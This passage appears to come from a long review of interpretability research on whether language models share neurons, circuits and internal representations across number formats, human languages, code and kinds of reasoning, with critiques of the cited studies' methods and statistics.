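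These scores are less impressive when compared with those of circuits that do no arithmetic. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for turning number words into digits without calculating anything scored 0.54 on digit sums, and a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects scored 0.24. Much of what the two arithmetic circuits share may therefore be machinery for handling numbers in general. The researchers found less of this transfer when they made each circuit only as large as its own task required. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so two formats could use the same block but different neurons within it.

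### Three formats with the same neurons

Naganna and colleagues studied neurons in Llama-3-8B and two smaller related models, using arithmetic problems written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The format mattered a great deal for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 73.3% of multiplications in Python but only 21.0% in symbols, even though symbols look simpler.

The researchers used attribution patching to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, ranked these with real patching, and kept those that ranked high in all three formats. They used only problems that the model had solved, which avoids the difficulty with wrong answers. In the later layers, they then disabled either the shared neurons or all the others by setting each neuron's activation to its average value.

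Disabling the shared neurons damaged performance in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen the shared neurons for their importance in each format. Keeping only the shared neurons was a more demanding test. For addition and subtraction, a few hundred neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance, so the neurons specific to one format contributed little. This test left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they could still have contained machinery specific to a format.

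The researchers also took arithmetic problems that the model had solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

This transfer is the study's main evidence for gating, but it may have copied a finished answer instead of activating the calculation. The successful run used the same two numbers, and the copied neurons are in layers where the model may already have worked out the answer. From layer 19 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers onward, a probe could usually read the answer from the activations in all three formats. All three formats also ended with the answer in digits, so the shared neurons could be the ones that output it.

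The neurons' apparent roles add to this suspicion. In Llama-3-8B, at least three quarters of the labels the researchers gave the shared addition neurons describe the result, such as its range or last digits, rather than the numbers being added. Better tests of gating would be to copy neurons from before the answer becomes readable, or to use a format that requires answers in words.

### Predicting individual answers

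The MIT researchers also tested whether a model uses its digit circuit more on the word problems it gets right. For each problem, they added up the scores of the circuit's neurons. Because M runs from 0 to 1, a total of 0.5 suggests these neurons account for about half of the shift from one answer to the other.

In English, 12 of the 13 models used the circuit significantly more on correct answers, as did 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations between circuit use and correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. The relationship is real but modest, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in whether answers are correct.

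The result also held when the researchers patched the digit circuit instead of relying on the attribution estimate. Patching restored more of the original preference on problems that the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and in each language it was larger on average than the correlation for random neurons.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers selected problems so that 80% of the answers in each format were correct. The circuit from any of the four formats, not only digits, then predicted success in all the others, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. Even the Italian circuit predicted which digit problems the model would solve. We would expect this if all four formats used one arithmetic component to different degrees.

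However, the difficulty of the sums could explain part of the pattern. A sum with three terms and a carry is harder in any format, and it may activate the usual neurons less consistently. Repeating the analysis among sums of the same length, with and without a carry, would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Why failure is easier to predict than success

The model almost always failed when it didn't use the digit circuit, and sometimes failed even when it did. This makes sense if the circuit performs one of several necessary steps. To solve a sum in words, the model also has to read the number words and write the answer. For example, if it manages each of these 70% of the time and the circuit always calculates correctly when used, the model succeeds 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time with the circuit and never without it.

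The models' low accuracy on problems written in words makes the asymmetry look stronger than it is. In Italian, the median model got only 6.8% of the answers right, so always predicting failure would be right 93% of the time without looking inside the model. A fairer test would use problems that the model solves half the time and compare how often it fails when use is low with how often it succeeds when use is high.

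Entropy is a simpler signal than use of the digit circuit, and often predicts correctness better. It measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and is low when the model strongly favours one. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian, while circuit use accounted for 11.0%, 5.3% and 6.0%. Circuit use still added information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as two probes that the researchers had trained on 2,000 digit problems to predict correctness. Entropy is the better choice for only deciding which answers to trust, but circuit use is more useful for explaining failures because entropy doesn't show which part of the model is involved.

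### The same neurons can do different things

de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap and success go together, or of when the relationship should break down. They also can't infer from shared neurons that two formats use the same algorithm.

Neurons shared across formats often do a somewhat different job in each. Naganna and colleagues classified the rules of thumb that each shared neuron seemed to implement. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, compared with only 20 to 25% for subtraction, multiplication and division. Most of the others had partly matching roles, and the agreement was well above chance.

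So the arithmetic results support a domain component better than a separate routine for each format, at least in the later layers. They don't show whether this component helps with other kinds of reasoning.

### A circuit for syllogisms

The closest precedent for logic is a study of GPT-2 Medium, which was already an old model at the time. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a circuit that completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". They then tested the same circuit on arguments that keep this logical form but replace the letters with everyday words.

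The circuit corrects an early mistake. Early attention heads favour B, because B followed "all A are" the first time. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice, and a head in layer 11 suppresses it. Later heads then carry C to the end of the prompt. The circuit was necessary and sufficient on letters, and it remained so when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or replaced "All … are" with "Each … is".

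With everyday words, disabling the circuit lowered performance whether or not the premises were true, so the circuit was still necessary. It was also sufficient when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But it couldn't restore normal performance when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

Kim and colleagues suggest that other attention heads, which encode knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit. To check this, they changed only the subject, such as "men", which should make no difference to the choice between "mortal" and "humans". When the terms were letters, the model's average preference for the right ending stayed the same. When they were everyday words, it fell by 0.66, measured in the model's raw output scores, although the effect varied widely between examples.

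This failure differs from the one in arithmetic. Disabling the logic circuit made the model's performance on everyday content even worse, which suggests that the model was still using the circuit, along with other influences. Activating a component may therefore not be enough to get a right answer.

It's also doubtful that the circuit is a piece of general logic. Suppressing a repeated term gives the right answer here, but it could also give C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. GPT-2 Medium chose the right ending over the repeated term in only 67% of the original arguments, and it did worse than chance on eight of the 15 valid forms of syllogism the researchers tested. They conclude that the mechanism doesn't amount to abstract logical rules.

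The researchers found similar activation patterns in some other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 100% of the arguments with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false premises. Pythia-1B also had the pattern but solved only 30% of the arguments with letters, so, as in arithmetic, models with similar internal activity didn't always succeed.

Later work has mostly studied the influence of beliefs through models' outputs rather than their internal workings. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models tested still did better when logic and intuition agreed. SemEval, a series of shared challenges for language-processing systems, had a 2026 task on separating content from formal reasoning. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), combined neural and symbolic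 methods. Such a system may avoid the influence of beliefs by using a separate program for the logic, in which case we couldn't tell from its success whether the language model has its own logic circuit.

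## Checking whether formats share an internal representation

Two formats could activate different neurons and still lead to the same internal state. Researchers can check for this by comparing the vectors each layer outputs for the two formats. If "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" produce nearly the same vector halfway through the model, the later layers can process them the same way.

### Decoding, sharing and writing out

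In the usual proposal, the early layers work out what the input means, the middle layers reason with a representation of that meaning that is the same for every format, and the late layers write the result in the format the text calls for. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (a separate study from *Reasoning or Reciting?*), call the shared representation a "semantic hub", after a theory about the human brain.

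A logic core in the middle layers would fit kenshin9000_'s claim well. If the early layers couldn't decode a rare format, the core wouldn't get the problem in a usable form, and the model would fail even though its reasoning was intact. The main alternative is that the model represents and processes each format separately, in its own region of the vector space.

The basic test is whether

sim(M(x), M(y)) > sim(M(x), M(u))

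where x and y express the same content in two formats, u is unrelated content in the same format as y, and M gives the model's vector at a chosen layer. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The unrelated text is needed because any two vectors from the same layer may be fairly similar.

### Why a shared representation is weaker evidence than a shared procedure

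Suppose a model has one routine for adding numbers written as digits and another for adding numbers written as words, and both end with a vector that represents 66. The two vectors would match closely even though the model did the calculations separately. They might also match just because both represent something simpler, such as the fact that the problem is an addition or the rough size of the numbers.

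A model may also hold information without using it well. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a number's size could be decoded from the activations with probes across notations, but the models were poor at stating which of two numbers in different notations was larger.

Different components can also do the same job. *Same Task, Different Circuits* compared five tasks in text and in images, and found that the two circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components on average. Yet when the researchers swapped the parts that read the question, or the parts that produce the answer, performance hardly changed, even though those parts overlapped little.

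To support the reuse claim, researchers need to show that the same operation acts on the representation whichever format it came from. They do this best by changing the representation and predicting the specific new answer the model will give.

### Evidence from languages

Researchers have tested the three-stage arrangement most thoroughly with human languages, where translators can supply versions with the same meaning. Wu and colleagues used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. In all four models they tested, the internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also found that similarity peaked in the middle layers for English and several other languages.

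Wu and colleagues also applied the model's last step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to vectors from earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which token each vector is closest to. From about layer 17 until layer 31, Llama-3's vectors for Chinese text were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. The pattern was reversed in a model trained mainly on Chinese, so the shared representation seems to be closer to the language that dominated training.

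A shared representation doesn't require one dominant training language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Internal features responded most evenly to the five languages in the middle layers of the 12-layer models, even when each language other than English made up only 2.5% of the text. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not.

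Languages with a small share of the training data still reached the common middle layers, which bears on the theory that a format's share decides whether it works. Harrasse and colleagues attribute the weaker results outside English to faint features in the late layers, weak groups of features in the middle, and a tokenizer that cuts words into fragments. Fragmentation hurt Arabic even with a balanced tokenizer, because the first few layers had to put the words back together. However, their measure would count a feature that responds to commas in all five languages as fully multilingual, even though it doesn't represent any meaning.

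In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used a stronger test. They had Llama 2 7B translate "book" from German into Italian and "lemon" from French into Chinese, then copied the vector at the end of the "book" prompt into the same place in the "lemon" prompt. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it wrote "book" in Italian. The model evidently determines the output language before the word, so the two can vary separately.

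The researchers then averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average in place of the vector for "lemon". The model wrote "book" in Chinese, and translation improved compared with using a vector from a single language. If each language had its own representation, the average should have been unusable. The improvement may come partly from averaging out noise, but the average still had to be usable. The finding held in six other models. However, translating a single word requires little reasoning, so these experiments are evidence for shared concepts and not for shared logic.

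Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went further by changing the operation. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers that uses 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features led to an answer and checked the result by intervening in the original model.

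The prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts of the circuit that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three of the researchers' simplified diagrams. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in the right language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The researchers could also change only the output language.

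These are specific predictions about new answers, so they are much better evidence than similar vectors. However, the synonym experiment required unnaturally strong activation. The researchers set the new features to six times their normal level, and the intervention began to work at about four times in every language.

The first and last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku were highly specific to each language, and the middle layers much less so. Anthropic also reports that larger models share more circuitry between languages. But English had a privileged role here too, since the multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations.

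### Addition where nobody wrote a sum

The same study probably contains the best evidence for a shared arithmetic procedure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit. The second set includes a feature that activates when the model is adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and this feature makes answers ending in 5 more probable.

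Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts in which this feature was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a list of costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820.

A third was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* that stopped just before the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

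None of these texts looks like a sum, least of all the citation, so we would not expect a routine tied to one way of writing arithmetic to be active there. The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given the Python line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying "9", but other features, which responded to the expression having another step, helped turn the 9 into 27.

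Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. They found the unusual texts by looking for places where the feature was active, so we don't know how often the model adds numbers in prose without using that feature. They also leave open how the model recognises that a citation requires addition, which is probably the step where format gating occurs, if it occurs at all.

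The feature works like an entry in an addition table, so it is a rule of thumb. The result supports a domain component for arithmetic that consists partly of such rules.

### Digits, formulas and Python

Wu and colleagues extended their comparison to other formats, including arithmetic. The vector for "5+3" was similar to that for "five plus three", as expected from the similar meanings of the individual words. It was also more similar to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, which they find more interesting. But this may reflect the size of the numbers, because expressions with the same value tend to contain numbers of similar size, while many of the others contained much larger numbers. A stricter test would compare "5+3" with "two plus seven", which has a different value but numbers of similar size. The extra similarity between exact translations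 fell to nearly zero in the later layers.

Wu and colleagues then tried to steer the calculation. They took the difference between the model's vectors for "three" and "two" in English sentences and used it to push the 3 in "4=1+3" toward 2. In up to about 90% of cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1", giving "4=1+2+1". They take this correction as a sign that they had changed the model's reasoning.

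The experiment shows that English number words and digits share some representation, but not that they share a procedure for adding. The model could have made the correction by reading its own output, since adding "+1" is the obvious way to make "4=1+2" true. It might do the same if a user had typed those characters. The intervention also came late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, where it may have changed only which digit the model was about to write.

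The evidence for code is weaker. In Python lists, the middle layers of Llama-2 leaned towards the English word "and" after a comma, even though the next token had to be a list item. The researchers also turned `range(end)` into `range(0, end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases by adding a vector for "start" minus "end". So English words can affect how the model writes code. But the researchers had no matching pairs of English and Python to compare. They considered pairing functions with their descriptions, but found that the match was often too loose to produce similar vectors.

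Their best-controlled comparison used logical formulas. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", for example, marks Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. A sentence and its formula share most of their words, which guarantees some similarity, so the researchers compared each sentence with both its own formula and the same formula with the names swapped. In most models, the sentence's representation was closer to that of the correct formula, though BLOOM, an older model, did little better than chance. Most models therefore represented who did what in a way that was partly common to both formats.

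### A proposed reasoning subspace

In May 2026, Yuan and Su's *Beyond Language* made the much stronger claim that prose, mathematics and code share a "Format-Agnostic Reasoning Subspace" of only ten dimensions. A subspace is a limited set of directions within a model's vector space. The five models tested, which range from GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion weights) to Llama-3.1-8B, have vector spaces of between 1,600 and 4,096 dimensions.

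The researchers chose 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, causes and space, such as modular arithmetic and the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q". They wrote three examples of each concept in six forms: English prose, Chinese prose, French prose, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. For each of the 324 texts, they recorded the vector at the last token in every layer.

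Most of the variation followed the form, but the concept was also detectable. A probe trained to recognise the concepts in one form identified them in another 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

To find the ten dimensions, Yuan and Su averaged the 18 vectors for each concept at a given layer, which largely cancels out the differences between forms. They then used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. These directions captured 85% to 87% of the variation, and Yuan and Su take this as evidence that reasoning occupies very few dimensions. But 18 points can vary in at most 17 directions, so this method could not have found a large number of dimensions.

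They tested the subspace by patching. If h_src is the vector from the source text and h_tgt is the vector from the target text, the new vector is

h_patched = h_tgt + BᵀB(h_src − h_tgt)

The rows of B are the ten directions. Multiplying by BᵀB keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them, so the model gets ten dimensions from the source and everything else from the target. The score is the share of the target's ten most probable next tokens that are still in the top ten after the patch.

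### The gap between mathematics and code

Yuan and Su first replaced the whole vector. When they put vectors from English prose into mathematical texts, the average score ranged from 0.65 to 0.73 across the five models, compared with 0.16 to 0.22 when the target was Python. They conclude that the important division is between formats that describe reasoning, such as prose and mathematics, and formats that carry it out step by step, such as code.

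Yuan and Su's results for Chinese count against this. English and Chinese prose both describe reasoning, yet patching from English to Chinese scored only 0.27 to 0.50, well below the score for English to mathematics in every model. The score depends on the next tokens, so it may largely reflect how similarly the two texts continue. A Chinese text probably continues in Chinese, while a Python function probably continues with a line break and more code. Yuan and Su could check this by comparing the models' predictions for the two texts without any patch.

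The Python texts may also differ from the English ones in content. In the example for "if P then Q", the English text says that the ground is wet if it rains, that it rains, and that the ground is therefore wet. The Python version defines a function that returns q if p is true. It contains no mention of rain, no premise and no conclusion. Naganna and colleagues used sums whose content matched across formats, and Python and word problems shared many neurons. The gap that Yuan and Su found is therefore weak evidence that code uses separate reasoning mechanisms.

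### Does the subspace do the reasoning?

The main causal claim rests on a comparison of four kinds of patch:

| What the patch replaces | Target's top ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| The ten proposed directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions that vary most overall | 60–74% |
| The whole vector | 44–56% |

The patching test can't show that the ten directions carry the reasoning, though Yuan and Su describe this subspace as "causally sufficient" for reasoning across forms. The source and target always expressed the same concept, so the ideal result was an unchanged output, and a patch that does nothing would get a perfect score. Random directions scored even better than the ten directions.

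They reply that replacing random directions has almost no effect because those directions carry little information, whereas deleting the proposed ones does change the output. This is a fair point, but the change was small. By the study's own measure, deleting five directions that distinguish the forms changed the output probabilities of the four newer models 14 to 21 times as much as deleting the ten concept directions. The high score may just mean that the concept directions have little influence on the next token.

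The method also makes a high score more likely. The proposed directions contain very little information about form, so two texts on the same concept should already have similar values along them, and swapping those values changes little. A fairer control would use random changes of the same size as those made by the swaps.

Another problem is that the reported scores for all five models lie above their own 95% confidence intervals. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the score is 94.3% and the interval runs from 87% to 90%. An average should normally lie inside an interval calculated from the same data, so the scores and intervals probably come from different sets of results. For Mistral-7B, the headline score of 95.5% also appears in a breakdown labelled English to mathematics at the best layer. If the headline scores cover only that pair, they don't include code.

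The texts may be the most serious weakness. Yuan and Su state that each one includes its conclusion, and they recorded the vector after the last token, so the models read finished arguments and never had to reach an answer. In the published example, the Python function is named `modus_ponens` after the rule, so a probe could detect the concept without any reasoning by the model.

Yuan and Su also found the directions using only some of the concepts and tested them on the rest. With nine concepts held out, a probe still identified 29% to 43% of the examples correctly. They compare this with a baseline of 5.6%, although guessing among nine concepts would succeed 11% of the time. The accuracy is still well above chance, which suggests that the directions capture something more general than the concepts used to find them.

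So the study supports the modest claim that models represent a text's topic partly independently of its form. A test of the larger claim should use texts that stop before the conclusion, with different concepts or numbers in the source and target. If copying the ten dimensions from "7 + 5" into a Python version of "7 − 5" changed the answer from 2 to 12, those dimensions would be encoding the operation. Dumas and colleagues have already used this kind of test for translation, replacing "lemon" with "book".

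### Carrying an operation from one format to another

A small study from August 2026, Shan's *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, comes closer to testing for a common procedure. It used three sets of 16 symbols: the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. Given a symbol, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to return the next one, the previous one or the mirror image, which swaps the first symbol in the set with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on.

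For each symbol x, Shan calculated the difference between the model's vectors for two operations:

Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x)

This difference was then added to the vector for a symbol in another set, five places further along. For example, the difference for the integer 3 was added in the problem "next after i". If the difference carries the operation, the answer should change from j to h. Copying a finished answer can't produce this result, because the source problem contains no h. In the arithmetic transfer by Naganna and colleagues, by contrast, the source and target contained the same numbers.

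Shan specified 36 possible transfers and the tests they had to pass in advance, and held back part of the data to confirm the results. The controls included the wrong operation and 32 random vectors of the same length as the real difference. Only one transfer, the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, passed on both the initial and the held-back data.

The other 35 transfers did not all fail, because some never qualified for testing. A transfer qualified only if the model could reliably solve the ordinary problems. Only 12 qualified in the first round, of which five passed, and only six in the second, of which three passed. The successful transfer worked with only one wording of the instructions, in two neighbouring layers of one model.

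Even a successful transfer leaves some doubt about whether the formats share a procedure. The difference might carry only the instruction "go back instead of forward", which separate routines for integers and letters could then carry out. The synonym experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same weakness. To rule out separate routines, researchers would have to disable the units that carry out the operation on integers and check whether the model can still do it on letters. Shan also cites *Causality Is Not Invariance*, which found that vectors that change a model's behaviour in one format don't necessarily work the same way in another.

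### When the common representation comes too late

Images are the clearest exception to the three-stage arrangement. In the models that *Same Task, Different Circuits* examined, the vectors for image content became similar to those for the equivalent text only in the later layers, too late for that information to have much effect on the tokens that followed the image.

The researchers copied the image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and reran the model from there. Without any training, this closed an average of about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, since the image information passes through several layers twice. Still, the result suggests a form of gating that a comparison of circuits alone would miss. A model can have the components to solve a problem yet fail because it forms a usable representation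 of the problem only after the layers that would use it.

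## Checking whether one component serves different kinds of reasoning

A component that the model uses for digits, words and code could still only do arithmetic. To test whether it also serves other kinds of reasoning, researchers can disable the units that matter for one task and measure the model's performance on all the others. If the component is general, the model should get worse at syllogisms, arithmetic, code and reasoning about physical objects, with little harm to its grammar.

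### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han and colleagues ran this test with 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language (such as choosing between "stand" and "stands"), 20 tested formal reasoning, nine tested physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats or sinks) and nine tested social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). The researchers chose these domains because people appear to use a different brain network for each. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights.

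Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers scored the feed-forward neurons by attribution patching and selected the top 0.1% for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the other tasks with those neurons disabled. To disable a neuron, they gave it the activation it would have had on the other problem in the pair.

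The neurons for two tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.05%. So tasks in the same domain shared roughly 23% of their neurons, and tasks in different domains shared roughly 6%.

The ablations separated the domains more sharply. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 points. The losses for each domain were as follows:

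| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The 25.9-point average is weighted toward formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average of about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

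These results are hard to reconcile with a single component for all reasoning. If the models used the same neurons to complete a syllogism and to predict whether a lamp will break, disabling the formal-reasoning neurons should have lowered scores in the other domains by much more than three points.

There is, however, weak evidence of a broader component. The domain averages imply that disabling neurons for one kind of reasoning lowered scores on the other two kinds by about 4 points, but lowered language scores by only about 0.4. A general logic component would produce the same pattern, but with much larger drops. Another possibility is that the shared neurons only help the model choose between two options named in the question, which some tasks in all three reasoning domains require and none of the language tasks do.

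The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers count. When they took the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling that many neurons lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. The drop could mean that many neurons with small individual effects serve all kinds of reasoning, or just that a model works badly without 5% of its neurons. Disabling a random 5% would help distinguish these explanations.

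### Arithmetic, logic and code

The case for a formal-reasoning component is stronger. The formal domain includes nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on code and simple algorithms. Most of the arithmetic tasks and all of the logic tasks came in matching symbolic and verbal versions, with sums in digits and in words, and syllogisms in logical notation and in English. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats used the same neurons, and that mathematics and code shared substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning.

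A program also sorted the tasks into four groups using only the neuron overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. If arithmetic, logic and code each relied on separate neurons, the program would probably have put them in different groups.

The researchers give no separate overlap figures for arithmetic, logic and code, so it is less clear how much logic shares with arithmetic and code. The 32-point average loss doesn't settle this either, because a third of the pairs behind it are tasks of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks. If those pairs had lost 60 points each, the pairs of different types would have lost only about 18 on average.

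Another problem is that, in three of the four logic tasks, the method may miss the neurons that perform the deduction. The two versions of each task have the same premises and differ only in whether the question is "Which is right?" or "Which is wrong?" A neuron that represents the valid conclusion should therefore have the same activation in both versions, which would make its attribution score zero. The method can still find neurons that respond to "right" or "wrong" and select the answer accordingly.

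The fourth logic task avoids this problem. The task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from premises such as "All chefs are doctors. Some writers are not doctors", and the second version changes the conclusion. The overlap between this task and arithmetic would be the most useful number in the study for judging whether a "logic core" exists.

Similar answers may also inflate the overlap. About 13 of the 20 formal tasks have a number as the answer, and Han and colleagues scored the neurons at the last token before the answer. A neuron that makes "7" more probable could therefore rank high for both arithmetic and code without doing either. Their method of disabling neurons would exaggerate such a neuron's importance, because it makes the neuron raise the probability of a wrong number. When they instead set each neuron to its average activation, the loss within formal reasoning fell from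 32.9 to 8.0 points in Qwen2.5-32B. The loss in other domains fell by a similar proportion, from 2.7 to 0.6, so the neurons were still specific to formal reasoning. But the model depended on them much less than the 32.9-point loss suggests.

The study's existing tasks could test whether code and arithmetic share neurons only because both involve writing numbers, since some of the code tasks have answers such as "apple" or "win". If these tasks share as many neurons with arithmetic as the code tasks with numerical answers do, the overlap must have another cause.

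On balance, the study makes a component shared by arithmetic and code fairly plausible, and one that also performs logical deduction somewhat less so.

### Vocabulary, failed tasks and chess

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so a model might group them by topic without doing any reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time in language, but only 3% in formal, 5% in physical and 9% in social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but didn't separate those three from one another. GPT-2 can presumably tell words about feelings from words about materials, so this is some evidence that topic alone doesn't produce the groups.

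GPT-2 scored below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. The method looks for neurons that make the answers differ, so there was little to find. A better control would be a model that can do arithmetic but not physical reasoning. If the groups of neurons depend on ability, that model should have a clear group for arithmetic and none for physical reasoning.

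The researchers also compared neuron overlap with prompt similarity. Grouping the tasks by sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning, matched the domains only half as well as grouping them by neurons (0.39 against 0.78). But being in the same domain raised overlap by only 0.14 standard deviations once the researchers controlled for the embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for cruder measures based on individual words. Similarity of meaning therefore probably explains some of the grouping, but not all of it.

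For the six large models, Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model got both versions right at least 60% of the time, and within those tasks only the problems it solved. Only 29 of the 46 tasks qualified in every model. This filtering makes the neuron sets more trustworthy, since they come from successful reasoning, but it excludes the failures that the gating hypothesis is about. For example, five of the six models didn't qualify on multiplication and division with three numbers written in words, a task where the format might have kept them from using what they knew.

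None of the tasks involves chess. Choosing a chess move could rely on the formal neurons, on the physical ones because the board is spatial, or on neither. It would be easy to extend the design to chess by using pairs of positions where moving one piece changes the best move.

### When disabling one task's neurons breaks everything

In some models, disabling the neurons for one task ruins performance on nearly all the others, an effect that could easily be mistaken for evidence of a general component. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three sets of law questions and on school maths, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they set the most important 0.5% of neurons to zero. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, this brought scores on nearly every task close to zero, whichever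 task the neurons came from.

But translation collapsed along with the other tasks, so the damage wasn't specific to reasoning. Onami and colleagues then looked for neurons that ranked high for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B, 316 of the 5,529 neurons selected for each task did. When the researchers disabled only the rest of a task's neurons, the damage was mostly limited to that task. The general collapse had therefore come from the 316 shared neurons, about 6% of those originally disabled, which the model needed for almost anything.

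Han and colleagues' large models didn't collapse in this way, possibly because the two studies scored neurons differently. Onami and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, which approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, so a neuron that the model always needs gets a high score. Han and colleagues scored only neurons whose activation differs between two versions of a problem. This helps avoid counting neurons that the model always needs as reasoning neurons, but it could also miss a general reasoning component whose activity is the same in both versions.

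Some of the scores in the law study are too strange to be strong evidence. GPT-OSS-20B got 11.2% on the physical questions, where guessing between the two choices would give 50%. Disabling the neurons associated with that test raised the score to 23.1%. Disabling random neurons raised Qwen3-8B's score on one law test from 14.2% to 43.6%. The models could probably work out some of the answers but didn't give them in a form that the scoring program could read. If so, some of the disabled neurons may have affected the form of the answer.

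The same doubt applies to their suggestion that some neurons are broadly important for reasoning. In four models, the neurons for law overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense. The tests for these three subjects were all multiple choice, unlike those for maths and translation, so the shared answer format may explain some of the overlap. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the law neurons also overlapped with those for maths, which a shared format can't explain. Adding a multiple-choice test of spelling or simple facts would show how much of the overlap comes from choosing among listed answers.

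### A logic circuit made of attention heads

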